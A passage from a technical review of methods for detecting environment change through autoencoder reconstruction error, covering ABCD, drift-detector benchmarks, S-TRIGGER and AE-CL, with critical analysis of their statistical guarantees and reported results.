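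The third test used ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. The score was the uncertainty of an image classifier. Up to 8,000 clean images preceded images with one of 15 corruptions at full strength. With 1,000 reference images and the longest quiet period, the median delay was 51 images for the new detector and 245 for the earlier one. These changes were all sudden, so only the Gaussian simulations provide evidence on gradual change. The proofs about delay do not cover gradual change either, because they assume the scores follow a single new distribution after the change.

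Even the slowest simulated drift moves the scores by 0.015 standard deviations per step, thirty times the robot's rate of 0.0005. When the drift starts at once, doubling its speed shortens the new detector's median delay from 65 to 41 steps, close to the factor of 1.6 given by the window formula. If that scaling held down to the robot's rate, the delay would be between 600 and 900 averages, or up to half an hour, but Liu and colleagues did not test drift that slow.

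The new detector raised no false alarms on 200 simulated streams of 4,500 unchanged scores each. The formal guarantee is looser than the nominal 5% because it also accounts for the chance that the reference sample is unrepresentative. With the simulation settings, the overall bound is 14.5%.

Liu and colleagues' results apply to any single score that a fixed function computes from each input. This includes the reconstruction error of a frozen autoencoder, although they did not test it, but excludes that of an autoencoder that keeps learning. The guarantee also requires independent scores, so a robot would at least have to sample its reconstruction errors at wide intervals or average them over long blocks. Either would also leave fewer scores to process. The faster of the two implementations can handle roughly 20,000 scores on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. That covers 33 minutes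 if the robot scores ten frames a second, or 11 hours if it averages the scores over two-second blocks.

### Martingales on autoencoder scores

The method of Cai and Koutsoukos remains the most direct use of reconstruction error in this family, but its guarantee is weaker than it first appears. They treat the p-values as independent, although they compute all of them from the same calibration set. They also draw several codes from the VAE for each image and compute a p-value for each code. This makes the result for that image more stable, but several p-values from one image are not separate evidence that the environment has changed. In a slow change, where no single image looks very odd, the evidence has to come from many images.

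*Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) also feeds a VAE-based score into a martingale, on the grounds that a single example is not a robust basis for an alarm. The β-VAE method mentioned above uses the code instead of the reconstruction. Its score is the Kullback–Leibler term of the VAE's loss for selected code numbers, and it could respond to a change like the shift along the diagonal. To detect changes over time, the method averages this divergence over the latest images and applies CUSUM to the moving average. The average only smooths the score and is not the reference, so slow drift can still accumulate in the sum.

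## Experiments on data streams with planted changes

To score a detector, researchers need to know when the data changed. This is unknown for most recordings, so they plant the changes themselves. For example, they might join 2,000 images of the digit 3 to 2,000 images of the digit 8 and feed them to the detector one at a time. The change comes after image 2,000, so an alarm at image 1,200 is false and an alarm at image 2,250 has a delay of 250 images. If no alarm follows the change, the detector has missed it. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of changes detected. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high.

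### How ABCD works

*Adaptive Bernstein Change Detector for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (Heyden, Fouché and colleagues, 2023) introduced ABCD, which applies a statistical test to reconstruction error. ABCD first collects at least 100 observations and trains an encoder-decoder model on them. The model can be principal component analysis (PCA), its nonlinear variant kernel PCA, or a small autoencoder with one hidden layer. ABCD then freezes the model and records the mean squared error of each new observation.

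After every observation, ABCD splits this record at up to 20 points and compares the mean error before and after each split. The record grows until there is an alarm, so a large change can trigger an alarm after a few dozen observations, while evidence of a small change has time to accumulate. This is called an adaptive window, and ADWIN, a 2007 detector for single series of numbers, also uses one. When ABCD raises an alarm, it reports the most significant split as the time of the change, discards everything before that split and trains a new model on the rest.

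The comparison uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far the mean of a sample is likely to be from the true mean. Let the two parts of the record have *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors with variances σ₁² and σ₂². If the true means are equal, the probability that the measured means differ by at least ε is at most

$$2\exp\left\{-\frac{n_1(\kappa\varepsilon)^2}{2\left(\sigma_1^2+\frac{1}{3}\kappa M\varepsilon\right)}\right\}+2\exp\left\{-\frac{n_2\big((1-\kappa)\varepsilon\big)^2}{2\left(\sigma_2^2+\frac{1}{3}(1-\kappa)M\varepsilon\right)}\right\}.$$

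The first term covers the case where the first mean is off by κε or more, and the second term covers the case where the second mean is off by (1 − κ)ε or more. At least one of these must happen for the means to differ by ε. The share κ can be any number from 0 to 1, and ABCD uses *n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), restricted to between 0.05 and 0.95. *M* is the largest possible distance between a single error and the true mean. ABCD substitutes the measured difference for ε, computes the bound for every split, and raises an alarm if the smallest result is below δ = 0.05.

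If the data after the change are unlimited, the second term vanishes, and the first part of the record needs at least

$$n_1 \ge 2\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\left(\frac{\sigma_1^2}{(\kappa\varepsilon)^2}+\frac{M}{3\kappa\varepsilon}\right)$$

errors. In Heyden and colleagues' example, *M* = 1 and both the rise and the standard deviation are 0.1. With κ = 1, this gives 7.38 × (1 + 3.33) ≈ 32 observations. The figure is a lower limit that ABCD can't quite reach, because its cap of 0.95 on κ raises it to 35. If the two parts are equally long, each needs 94.

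### Whether the false-alarm bound holds

The bound applies to a single split chosen in advance, but ABCD takes the minimum over 20 splits. If each split has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one could in principle reach 100%. ABCD also repeats the search after every observation. The stated limit of 5% therefore doesn't follow from the theorem. Dividing δ by 20 would restore the limit for a single step and raise the minimum number of observations in the example from 32 to 58. Allowing for 2,000 steps as well would raise that number to 124.

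In practice, the inequality is loose enough to hide much of this problem. With two equally long parts, ABCD raises an alarm only if the measured means differ by at least 4.2 standard errors, whereas Welch's test at the same level needs about 2. For independent and roughly Gaussian errors, the chance of a false alarm is then below 3 in 100,000 at one split and still far below 5% across 20 splits at one step. However, ABCD needs more than four times as much data as Welch's test to respond to the same measured rise. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, as a robot's might, a difference of 4.2 standard errors, calculated as if the errors were independent, arises by chance about one time in three.

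The choice of *M* weakens the guarantee further. When all inputs lie between 0 and 1, only *M* = 1 is guaranteed to hold, because an autoencoder could in principle return a white image for a black one. Heyden and colleagues found this far too cautious for the errors they observed and used *M* = 0.1. For a small change, such as a rise of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02, this lowers the minimum from 131 observations to 20. But Bernstein's inequality then applies only if no error lies more than 0.1 from the mean. A robot whose lens is briefly covered could break that condition without any lasting change in its environment. ABCD also uses variances estimated from the sample, while the theorem assumes the true ones. Its δ is therefore best treated as a sensitivity setting, and the number of false alarms it produces has to be measured in experiments.

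### ABCD's results

Heyden and colleagues built their streams from seven data sets, mostly by sorting the data by label so that each new label marked a change. Two sets contained real sensor readings, one from smartphones carried by people doing various activities (561 numbers per observation) and one from gas sensors (128 numbers). Three contained images of digits, clothes or everyday objects, with up to 1,024 pixels each, and two came from artificial generators. A change occurred roughly every 2,000 observations.

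The competing methods work directly on the observations. D3 trains a classifier to tell recent observations from older ones, the approach Hinder and colleagues prefer in their survey. WATCH measures the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. AdwinK runs one ADWIN detector per dimension and raises an alarm when enough of them detect a change, while IKS runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per dimension and raises an alarm when any of them does. The table shows each method's averages over the data sets, using the settings that gave it the best F1 score.

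| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall | Mean delay (observations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD, autoencoder | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 250 |
| ABCD, kernel PCA | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 312 |
| ABCD, PCA | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 442 |
| D3 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 251 |
| WATCH | 0.69 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 626 |
| AdwinK | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 400 |
| IKS | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 24 |

ABCD's advantage is its precision. With an autoencoder, about one in 25 of its alarms was false, compared with more than one in three for D3, which was just as fast. WATCH found every change but raised nearly as many false alarms as correct ones. Two features of the evaluation inflate every method's scores. An alarm counted as correct if it came at any time before the next change, so one that came well over 1,000 observations late could still count. The researchers also chose the best settings on the same streams they used for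 scoring.

ABCD assumes that any change in the distribution changes the mean reconstruction error. The paper's appendix gives a counterexample in which the data spread out along the direction that PCA keeps and the error stays the same, as the linear formula predicts. This effect seems to appear in the results too, where the PCA version missed 35% of the changes and the autoencoder version missed 13%. On the gas data and two of the image sets, PCA did worse with a larger code, and Heyden and colleagues suspect that the changes there lay along the directions PCA kept. Code size made little difference for the autoencoder and kernel PCA.

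Sorting by label also makes changes easier to detect. After each change, ABCD trains a new autoencoder on data from a single class, such as images of one digit, so the next class is unlike anything in its training data. An agent's autoencoder has usually been trained on many rooms or scenes, so it is more likely to reconstruct a new one well. Heyden and colleagues' results may therefore overstate how often an agent could detect a change from reconstruction error.

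A further experiment kept the models and the Bernstein test but replaced the adaptive window. With an autoencoder, recall averaged over many settings was 0.78 for adaptive windows, 0.40 for two sliding windows and 0.21 for a fixed reference window. Precision was at least 0.95 for all three. The low recall is expected from a strict test on short windows, because a modest rise in error can never become significant if the number of errors is limited. Sliding windows had a shorter mean delay (207 observations against 456), probably only because they detected mainly the easy changes.

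These results provide little evidence about slow change. By default, a transition took between 1 and 300 observations. A robot that records ten frames a second collects 300 in half a minute, whereas dust can take weeks to cover a lens.

### Naming the changed dimensions and the severity

To find which input dimensions changed, ABCD computes the squared error of each one before and after the change. It applies the Bernstein formula to these errors and lists the dimensions with a result below 2.5. The formula's two terms can add up to as much as 4, so this limit is not a probability. Heyden and colleagues chose 2.5 because it gave the best accuracy in their experiments.

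ABCD computes the severity by averaging the error over the listed dimensions and dividing the change in this average by its standard deviation before the change. If the average rises from 0.02 to 0.05 and the standard deviation was 0.01, the severity is 3. For a change of a given size, a p-value keeps falling as more data arrive, but the severity stays about the same.

Real data don't come with a list of changed dimensions, so the researchers tested both outputs on generated data, such as points inside a sphere whose centre and radius change. The autoencoder version classified 78% of dimensions correctly as changed or unchanged. In most of these streams, the number of changed dimensions varied at random between one and all of them, so a method that always listed every dimension would have been right about half the time. The severity had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the true size of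 the change, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether an agent should stop.

### Changes that ABCD misses

Heyden later took part in a broader test of ABCD, reported in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026). The researchers shuffled seven real data sets to remove any existing changes, then planted one change at a random point. They repeated this 50 times for each data set and kind of change. One version of ABCD received only the input features and used kernel PCA or an autoencoder. Its F1 score depended almost entirely on the kind of change.

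| Planted change (sudden) | F1 |
|---|---|
| The features of every observation are rearranged in a new fixed order | 0.98 |
| Observations with an above-median value of one feature disappear | 0.02 |
| One class becomes rarer | 0.00 |
| One class gets a different label, with the same features | 0.00 |

The last result had to be poor, since the inputs don't change. The two results above it are more informative because the input distribution does change. In the second row, about half of the observations disappear, but the model has already learned the kinds that remain, so it can reconstruct them as well as before. An agent is in the same position if part of its environment closes and it sees only familiar parts. The mean error could still change if some classes are harder to reconstruct than others, but in these data the change was evidently too small for ABCD's strict test to detect.

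Cerqueira and colleagues also planted gradual changes, in which the share of changed observations rose steadily over 500 to 2,500 observations. For the rearranged features, ABCD's recall fell from 0.96 to 0.76, and its precision was only 0.66. The scoring should have favoured the gradual case, because an alarm counted as correct if it came during the transition or within an equally long period afterwards. The benchmark did not include steady shifts in which every observation changes slightly, as when dust builds up on a lens.

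Its results for other detectors show why recall should never be the only measure used to judge a detector. GMA, a moving-average method that monitors a classifier's mistakes, had a recall of at least 0.97 for every kind of change, but at most 8% of its alarms were correct.

### Autoencoder detectors before and after ABCD

Autoencoders were used to monitor data streams before ABCD. *Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection in Streaming Data with Incremental Learning* (Li, Malialis and Polycarpou, 2023) describes two detectors from 2020. Jaworski, Rutkowski and Angelov monitored two measures of reconstruction quality, the squared error and the cross-entropy, and treated a variation in them as a sign of drift. Autoencoder Drift Detection (ADD), by Menon and Gressel, looked for changes in phishing data. It retrained the model when the error of a batch differed from that of the previous batch by more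 than a threshold, a comparison that makes slow change hard to detect.

*Adaptive Model Pooling for Online Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes ARCUS, a system that keeps a pool of autoencoders instead of one. ARCUS compares each model's mean error on the latest batch with its mean error on the batch that last updated it. It judges the difference with Hoeffding's inequality, which is similar to Bernstein's but uses the range of the errors and not their variance. If no combination of stored models fits well enough, ARCUS trains a new model and merges it with similar ones. When old conditions return, a model that fits them may still be in the pool.

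*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that combines ten VAEs, each with its own drift detector. It is designed to find rare anomalies, such as fraudulent card payments, while normal behaviour changes. Each detector uses the Mann–Whitney test to compare its VAE's losses on a reference window with those on the latest 180 to 220 observations. The test ranks all the losses together and checks whether one window tends to have higher ranks. A p-value below 0.01 starts a warning, and the system begins to store observations. If the p-value is below 0.001, the detector votes for an alarm. The system replaces its VAEs with new ones, trained on the stored observations, only when all ten detectors vote for an alarm.

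The VAEs keep learning between alarms, which could hide a slow change. The design reduces this risk because the current VAE recomputes the losses on the stored reference observations, so those losses rise if it forgets the old conditions. Li and colleagues didn't test this separately.

In the two examples that Li and colleagues show, a system with a single detector raised one false alarm in each stream, and the full system raised none. The false alarms were harmful because they replaced well-trained VAEs with new ones trained on little data. They also report that requiring all ten votes never caused a missed change in their experiments. However, ten votes are much weaker evidence than ten independent tests, because all the VAEs receive the same stream and an unusual run of observations can produce false votes from all of them at once.

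Most of the published scores measure how well the system finds anomalies, so they test the drift alarms only indirectly. The main score is the geometric mean of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal observations recognized as normal. Adding the drift detectors raised it from 0.68 to 0.82 on forest-cover data with a sudden change, and from 0.91 to 0.95 on simulated machine vibrations that shifted over 1,000 observations. The score barely changed on heart recordings in which nobody knows whether or when drift occurs.

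Li and colleagues also state that the system can detect a change in the correct labels when the inputs stay the same, which would contradict the proof that equal observations give equal errors. Three of their artificial data sets are supposed to contain such changes. In one, points inside a circle are normal and points outside are anomalies, and then the two swap roles. But at least 99% of the points are normal, so nearly all of them lie inside the circle before the swap and outside it afterwards. The inputs change drastically, which is enough to explain the detections.

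### Are stream detectors reliable alarms?

Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, concluded that the detectors they compared were "not fully reliable". None of the detectors used an autoencoder. One group of detectors monitored a classifier's mistakes, which requires correct labels, and the other compared distributions of inputs. On artificial data with a sudden change, ADWIN, which monitors mistakes, detected every change immediately and raised no false alarms. DDM and EDDM, two other well-known detectors in the same group, missed the change in all ten runs of every data set.

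Gradual changes lasted from 500 to 20,000 observations. When they lasted 10,000 or more, the false-positive rate of the detectors that monitored mistakes rose to as much as 100%. But each stream had only two unchanged batches, so two early alarms were enough to produce a rate of 100%. Some of the early alarms may also have been responses to new data that arrived before the official start of the change, because the software that generated the streams normally mixes in new data along an S-shaped curve. The detectors that compared inputs had steadier false-positive rates but reacted later.

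Results on real data were mixed. The Australian electricity records cover a change in market rules on 2 May 1997. ADWIN and one of the input-based methods identified the right week with no false alarm, but most of the others also flagged every earlier week in the test. In flight records that change at the weekend, no detector found the change without also flagging at least one of the two ordinary days before it.

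Later comparisons have found that a detector's performance depends heavily on the model that supplies the errors. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, paired the same detectors with different classifiers on one stream of gradual changes. With one classifier, DDM averaged about 238,000 observations between false alarms, missed 70% of the changes, and ranked best of three detectors on a commonly used combined score. With another, it averaged about 1,400 observations between false alarms, missed 40% of the changes, and ranked worst. ABCD's results with PCA and with an autoencoder differ for the same reason, so a published score applies to a particular combination of model and detector. Over 16 data sets and ten detectors, Iovine and colleagues also found that gradual changes were generally harder to detect than sudden ones.

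Default settings can make a detector look better or worse than it is, so *What Changed?* (2026) first looked for a setting at which each detector raised no false alarms on unchanged streams. None of the settings tried achieved this for DDM or EDDM. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, had such a setting, but with it the test missed every change in a standard artificial stream. ADWIN missed 60% of those changes.

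The most serious difficulty comes from shuffling real data, which removes unknown changes but also removes the dependence between neighbouring observations. Prati and de Faria set alarm thresholds on shuffled data and then ran their label-based detectors on the same kind of data in its original order. On two real streams, between 68% and 99% of runs without a planted change gave a false alarm. Dependence explained part of this, and natural changes in the data also contributed. Thresholds set on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then found almost none of the planted changes. A threshold that worked on a shuffled benchmark may therefore fail on a robot, which always receives its observations in their original order.

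## Experiments with agents that monitor their own autoencoder

The detectors in the previous section ran on prerecorded streams. An agent often also needs its autoencoder to act, so an alarm can signal when to retrain. S-TRIGGER, which Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat developed in 2018 and 2019, applies this idea.

### How S-TRIGGER detects a change and learns from it

The agent moves around in Flatland, a simple two-dimensional simulator, and sees a single row of 64 coloured pixels. A VAE compresses the 192 numbers in each view to 64. The training data are 500,000 views, collected while the agent acts at random for 1,000 episodes of 500 steps. Ordinary VAE training produced poor reconstructions here, so Caselles-Dupré and colleagues start with full weight on the Kullback–Leibler term and gradually lower it. They multiply the weight by 0.9995 after every batch of 128 views, so it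 falls to 0.14 after one pass through the data and to 0.02 after two. By the end of training, the VAE is therefore close to an ordinary autoencoder.

The agent applies Welch's t-test to reconstruction errors to detect a change in its environment. According to the first version of the work, *Continual State Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning using Generative Replay* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2018), each value in the test is the mean error on randomly collected views from 20 episodes, and ten such values make a batch. The agent compares a batch from the familiar environment with a new batch and reports a change if the p-value is below 0.01.

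An alarm starts retraining. To avoid catastrophic forgetting without storing old views, S-TRIGGER uses generative replay, a technique that Shin and colleagues introduced for classifiers in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017). The agent draws random codes from the prior and decodes them with the old VAE, which gives imitation views of the old environment. It then trains the same VAE on a mixture of new and generated views. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) gives the objective for classifiers, and the equivalent for a VAE is

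$$L = r\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}\sim\text{new}}\big[\text{loss}(\mathbf{x})\big] + (1-r)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}\sim\text{generated}}\big[\text{loss}(\mathbf{x})\big],$$

where *r* is the weight of the new data. S-TRIGGER's first experiment mixed 500,000 new views with as many generated ones, so *r* was ½.

With a perfect generator, replay would be equivalent to training on all the data at once. With an imperfect one, errors can build up, because each retrained VAE learns the oldest environment from views generated by its predecessor. Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars (2016), in *Expert Gate*, report a similar build-up of errors in classifiers that repeatedly retrain on an older model's outputs. The oldest environment's share of the training data also shrinks. If half the views are generated each time, its share is a half after one change, a quarter after two and less than a thousandth after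 ten. S-TRIGGER's experiments included at most two changes, too few to show whether either effect becomes a problem.

### The colour change and the mazes

The first experiment used two rooms that differed only in the colour of the food, which was red in one and green in the other. Over 5,000 repeats, the test found the change every time. When both batches came from the same room, it correctly reported no change 99.5% of the time. One sentence in the paper gives the decision rule backwards, rejecting "no change" when the p-value is greater than 0.01. The rule is correct in the method section and the first version's appendix, and the results make sense only with the correct rule.

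Caselles-Dupré and colleagues add that any p-value threshold between 0.05 and 0.0001 gives similar results. That is plausible for the pairs of different rooms, where the errors were far apart. It is surprising for the unchanged room, because a valid test at level 0.05 should raise a false alarm one time in 20, not one time in 200. Perhaps they count any accuracy above 95% as similar. If not, the two batches must have resembled each other more than independent batches would, for example because they shared some episodes.

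An agent that learned to collect green food using the retrained VAE's codes reached a mean reward of 257, compared with 112 for one that used the old VAE's codes. Replay preserved much of what the VAE had learned about the first room. Its reconstruction error there was 0.00033 after retraining with replay, compared with 0.0013 after training on the second room alone.

The second experiment used 100 sequences of three random mazes. From one maze to the next, the rooms and corridors changed in position, size and colour, and the food changed colour and grew larger. The agents detected the first change of maze with 99.82% precision and 99.38% recall, and the second with 99.69% precision and 99.29% recall.

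The paper describes 100 sequences of 400 tests each, which makes 40,000 tests, but it gives the total as 4,000. The reported recall of 99.38% fits 40,000 better. Half of the tests include a change, so 4,000 tests would include 2,000 changes, and recall could only take values 0.05 percentage points apart, such as 99.35% and 99.40%.

To measure the effect on behaviour, the researchers trained agents on one of the 100 sequences. In the first two mazes, agents with S-TRIGGER's VAE earned nearly twice as much reward as agents whose VAE had trained on each maze in turn without replay. But in the second maze, the S-TRIGGER agents earned 150, compared with 250 for agents whose VAE had trained on all three mazes together.

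### From prepared batches to a working agent

Half of the maze tests contained a real change. For the first change of maze, the figures imply 9,938 correct alarms per 10,000 tests with a change and about 18 false alarms per 10,000 tests without one, a false-alarm rate of about 0.18%.

A working agent would run many more tests when nothing has changed. If only one test in 10,000 follows a real change, then in a million tests the agent meets 100 changes and detects 99 of them. It also raises about 1,800 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms are correct, compared with a precision of 99.82% in the experiment. With the figures for the second change of maze, about 3% are correct. A robot that tests once a minute runs about 10,000 tests a week. If its environment changed once a week, it would raise 18 false alarms for every real change, and each false alarm would start retraining on a million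 views.

Requiring a second alarm from fresh data would make alarms much more reliable. If the two tests were independent, a million tests would give about 3 false confirmations and 99 correct ones, so 97% of confirmed alarms would be correct. For the tests to be independent, the agent would have to save extra reference errors for the second test while still in the old environment. It would also have to wait for another batch of new errors, which would delay the alarm.

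Even a single alarm takes a while. In both experiments, all the values in a batch came from one environment. A working agent's current batch contains a mixture of old and new values for some time after a change. If the change is very large compared with ordinary variation and *k* of the ten current values are new, Welch's statistic is approximately

$$t \approx 3\sqrt{\frac{k}{10-k}} .$$

The size of the change cancels out of *t*, because the mixture of old and new values raises the standard deviation as well as the mean. With nine degrees of freedom, *t* must exceed 3.25 for an alarm at level 0.01, which requires six new values. At 20 episodes per value, the agent must wait 120 episodes, however large the change. If each episode lasts 500 steps and the agent takes ten steps a second, the wait is 100 minutes. Averaging over fewer episodes would shorten the wait, but the values would be noisier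 and more dependent on each other.

The experiments also sampled views at random in both environments, so the agent's behaviour could not affect the comparison. Outside the experiments it probably would, because the VAE trained on views from an agent that acted at random, whereas an agent that has learned to collect food will see much more food at close range. As the agent improves, this change in behaviour alone could trigger an alarm.

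All the changes were sudden. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues leave continuous change to future work and suggest dividing it into discrete steps as a possible solution. S-TRIGGER could miss slow change for the reasons given in the analysis of gradual change, particularly if the agent keeps renewing its reference batch.

### Changes that the alarm should ignore

S-TRIGGER argues that adding another copy of a known obstacle should leave the error distribution unchanged, since the VAE needs no retraining. This insensitivity can be useful because the agent doesn't retrain every time someone moves a familiar object.

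The argument assumes that an autoencoder reconstructs familiar objects equally well in new arrangements. *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Meyer, White and Machado, 2023) shows that it may not. They trained autoencoders and policies in Minigrid, a set of simple grid worlds, while periodically moving the same walls and objects to new random positions. Each time, the reconstruction error jumped and the old policy no longer worked well. The jump was much smaller for a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that builds its code from a fixed number of learned vectors. Agents with a VQ-VAE also earned the most reward per layout, so the autoencoder that was best for learning would have given the weakest sign that the environment had changed.

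This doesn't refute the obstacle example, because Meyer and colleagues first trained their autoencoders on a single fixed layout, so the new positions were unfamiliar. Flatland places its obstacles at random during training, and a VAE trained that way should react less to an additional obstacle. Whether a rearrangement raises the error therefore depends on how varied the training data were.

Changes that look familiar but alter the task are harder to detect. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) built a set of these for Minigrid in *NovGrid*. In one, a yellow key opens the door at first, and later only a blue key does. In another, lava that used to end the episode becomes safe to walk on. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a later dissertation on these environments, points out that the agent cannot observe such a change directly and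 has to experience it. The table compares these cases with the earlier ones, assuming that the autoencoder is frozen and was trained on varied arrangements of the same objects.

| Change | Effect on the error | Does the autoencoder need retraining? | Does the policy need to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food turns from red to green | Rises | Yes | Yes, once the codes change |
| One more known obstacle | Little or none | No | Perhaps, to steer around it |
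| Only the blue key opens the door | Only through behaviour | No | Yes |
| Lava becomes safe | None while the agent avoids it | No | Only to use the shortcut |
| New wallpaper | Probably rises | Probably | Not if the codes still show the objects |

In the keys example, the agent carries the yellow key to the door and gets stuck there, so it now fails at its task. But each view is familiar and the autoencoder needs no retraining, so S-TRIGGER would be correct, by its own standard, not to signal a change. The mean reconstruction error might still shift because the agent spends so long in front of the door, unless views of the door are about as hard to reconstruct as the average view.

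The first version of the S-TRIGGER paper came close to testing a case like this. Its appendix includes a room where the food is blue, the same basic colour as the round obstacles. A VAE that had already learned to reconstruct blue obstacles might also have reconstructed the blue food well, but the appendix reports the agent's rewards and not whether the test detected the change.

Lava that has become safe is even harder to discover. An agent that avoids lava receives exactly the same views and rewards as before, so monitoring the reward wouldn't help either. The agent would have to risk stepping on the lava again to notice the change. Balloch and colleagues call this a shortcut novelty, because the best solution has become shorter. They contrast it with a barrier novelty, such as a door that now needs two keys, which reduces the reward of an agent that carries on as before.

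New wallpaper causes the opposite problem. The dissertation calls changes that leave the best solution unchanged "nuisance novelties" and warns that they can disrupt methods that react to any change in the environment. An agent that monitors only one signal cannot tell these cases apart. It could use reconstruction error to decide when to retrain the autoencoder and reward to decide when to retrain the policy, but it would still miss the safe lava.

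### Recognizing a familiar environment

Judging by the errors the paper reports, S-TRIGGER would probably raise an alarm when the agent returns to a maze it has already learned, though by the same argument it should not. After training on all three mazes with replay, the VAE had a mean error of 0.0010 in the third maze and 0.0058 in the first. If the agent went back from the third to the first, its error would be almost six times as high. Welch's test would very probably report a change, and the agent would retrain in a maze it already knew.

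One solution is to store the normal error of each environment separately. *Life-Long Disentangled Representation Learning with Cross-Domain Latent Homologies* (Achille, Eccles and colleagues, 2018) did this in VASE, which appeared shortly before S-TRIGGER. For each batch of images, a classifier picks the most likely known environment. VASE accepts the match only if the reconstruction error is at most a set multiple of that environment's previous average and the batch uses the same parts of the autoencoder's code as that environment. The second condition could catch some changes that leave the error the same.

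Achille and colleagues tested VASE on image data sets, not on agents that learn to act. When they trained it on three data sets in turn, its accuracy at recognizing objects from the earlier sets fell by 5.4% on average. Removing only the step that identifies the environment increased the drop to 25.2%.

Aljundi and colleagues had already gone further in Expert Gate by training a separate autoencoder for each task. Expert Gate assigns each new image to the task whose autoencoder reconstructs it with the lowest error. They scaled all inputs the same way so that the errors of different autoencoders would be comparable. Expert Gate always picks a known task, however high the lowest error, so somebody has to specify when a task is new.

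*Continual Reinforcement Learning via Autoencoder-Driven Task and New Environment Recognition* (Erden, Gasmi and Faltings, 2025) adds the missing test and applies the idea to agents, in a method called AE-CL. For each environment, the agent trains a policy until it stops improving, saves the observations it receives and then trains an autoencoder on them. To set an error threshold for that environment, the agent divides held-out observations into batches, computes the mean error of each batch and fits a Gaussian to these means. The threshold is the Gaussian's 90th percentile in Minigrid and its 99th in Atari games.

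At the start of every episode, the agent passes its observations through all its autoencoders. If every autoencoder's error is above its own threshold, the agent treats the environment as new and trains another policy and autoencoder. If at least one error is below its threshold, the agent uses the policy paired with the autoencoder that has the lowest error. It does not check again until the next episode, so a mid-episode change goes unnoticed until then.

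Erden and colleagues trained agents on three Minigrid tasks (avoiding moving obstacles, crossing a gap in a strip of lava, and opening a door with a key) and on three Atari games (Breakout, Pong and BeamRider). They ran the Minigrid experiments eight times and the Atari experiments three times. For comparison, a second agent learned all the tasks with a single policy network. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The first three columns cover all tasks learned so far, and the last covers a long run of alternating tasks.

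| Agent | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | Alternating tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE-CL, Minigrid | 0.901 | 0.887 | 0.907 | 0.895 |
| Single policy, Minigrid | 0.907 | 0.430 | 0.324 | 0.283 |
| AE-CL, Atari | 0.951 | 0.939 | 0.945 | 0.942 |
| Single policy, Atari | 0.947 | 0.469 | 0.310 | 0.319 |

The single policy did well only on the latest task and earned almost no reward on the others, whereas AE-CL kept all three skills. AE-CL created exactly three pairs of policy and autoencoder in every run. Since a policy for one task is nearly useless in another, choosing the wrong policy often would have noticeably lowered the averages. The agent failed in only one of 50 sampled Minigrid episodes, in which it identified the task correctly but made a wrong move.

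With this ability, a returning agent can use the right policy from the first step instead of retraining. Because the networks are separate, learning a new task cannot damage performance on an old one. However, memory use grows with every new environment, as Erden and colleagues acknowledge, and so does the risk of false matches. The agent treats an environment as new only if every autoencoder reconstructs it poorly. If each autoencoder had an independent 2% chance of accepting a new environment by mistake, an agent with three would miss about 6% of new environments, and an agent with 50 would miss about 64%. Experiments with three very different tasks cannot show how serious this problem becomes.

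### What the 90% and 99% thresholds mean

AE-CL's perfect count in Minigrid seems at first hard to reconcile with its 90% threshold, which by design is exceeded by the error of about one familiar batch in ten. After learning its first task, the agent had only one autoencoder and then played 30 test episodes of that task. If each episode had a 10% chance of looking new, the probability of no false alarm would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, in one run and about one in a hundred billion across all eight runs.

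If the agent was free to add new networks during these episodes, the false-alarm rate must therefore have been far below 10%. One possible reason is that the check averaged more observations than each batch used to set the threshold. With nine times as many independent observations, the standard deviation of the average falls to a third. The 90% threshold then lies 3.8 of these smaller standard deviations above the mean, and fewer than one familiar episode in 10,000 would exceed it. Erden and colleagues don't say how many observations the check uses. Another possibility is that the first views of an episode were easier to reconstruct than later ones, so their error almost always fell below the threshold.

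They call the 99% threshold "stricter" and chose it for the Atari games because these look more alike. It is stricter only in that the agent needs stronger evidence to declare an environment new. For example, if the batch errors for a familiar game have a mean of 0.0100 and a standard deviation of 0.0010, the 90% threshold is 0.0113 and the 99% threshold is 0.0123. A new game with an error of 0.0120 would then count as new under the 90% threshold but as familiar under the 99% threshold. When environments look alike, the main danger is mistaking a new one for an old one, and a higher threshold makes this mistake more likely. The three games evidently differed enough that the higher threshold did not matter.

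### When only the reward changes

Erden and colleagues concede that AE-CL assumes every new task comes with a visible change. If only the reward changes, the agent continues with the old policy. They suggest adding the reward to the autoencoder's input and output and call this an easy extension, but they did not test it.

If AE-CL's autoencoder also reconstructed the reward, the designers would need to make at least two further changes. They would have to check the environment later in the episode, because AE-CL checks it at the start, before the agent has earned anything, and in many Minigrid tasks the only reward comes at the end. They would also have to give the reward much more weight in the reconstruction error. An Atari image in these experiments has 7,056 pixels, so an error of 1 in the reconstructed reward would add only about 0.00014 to the mean squared error.

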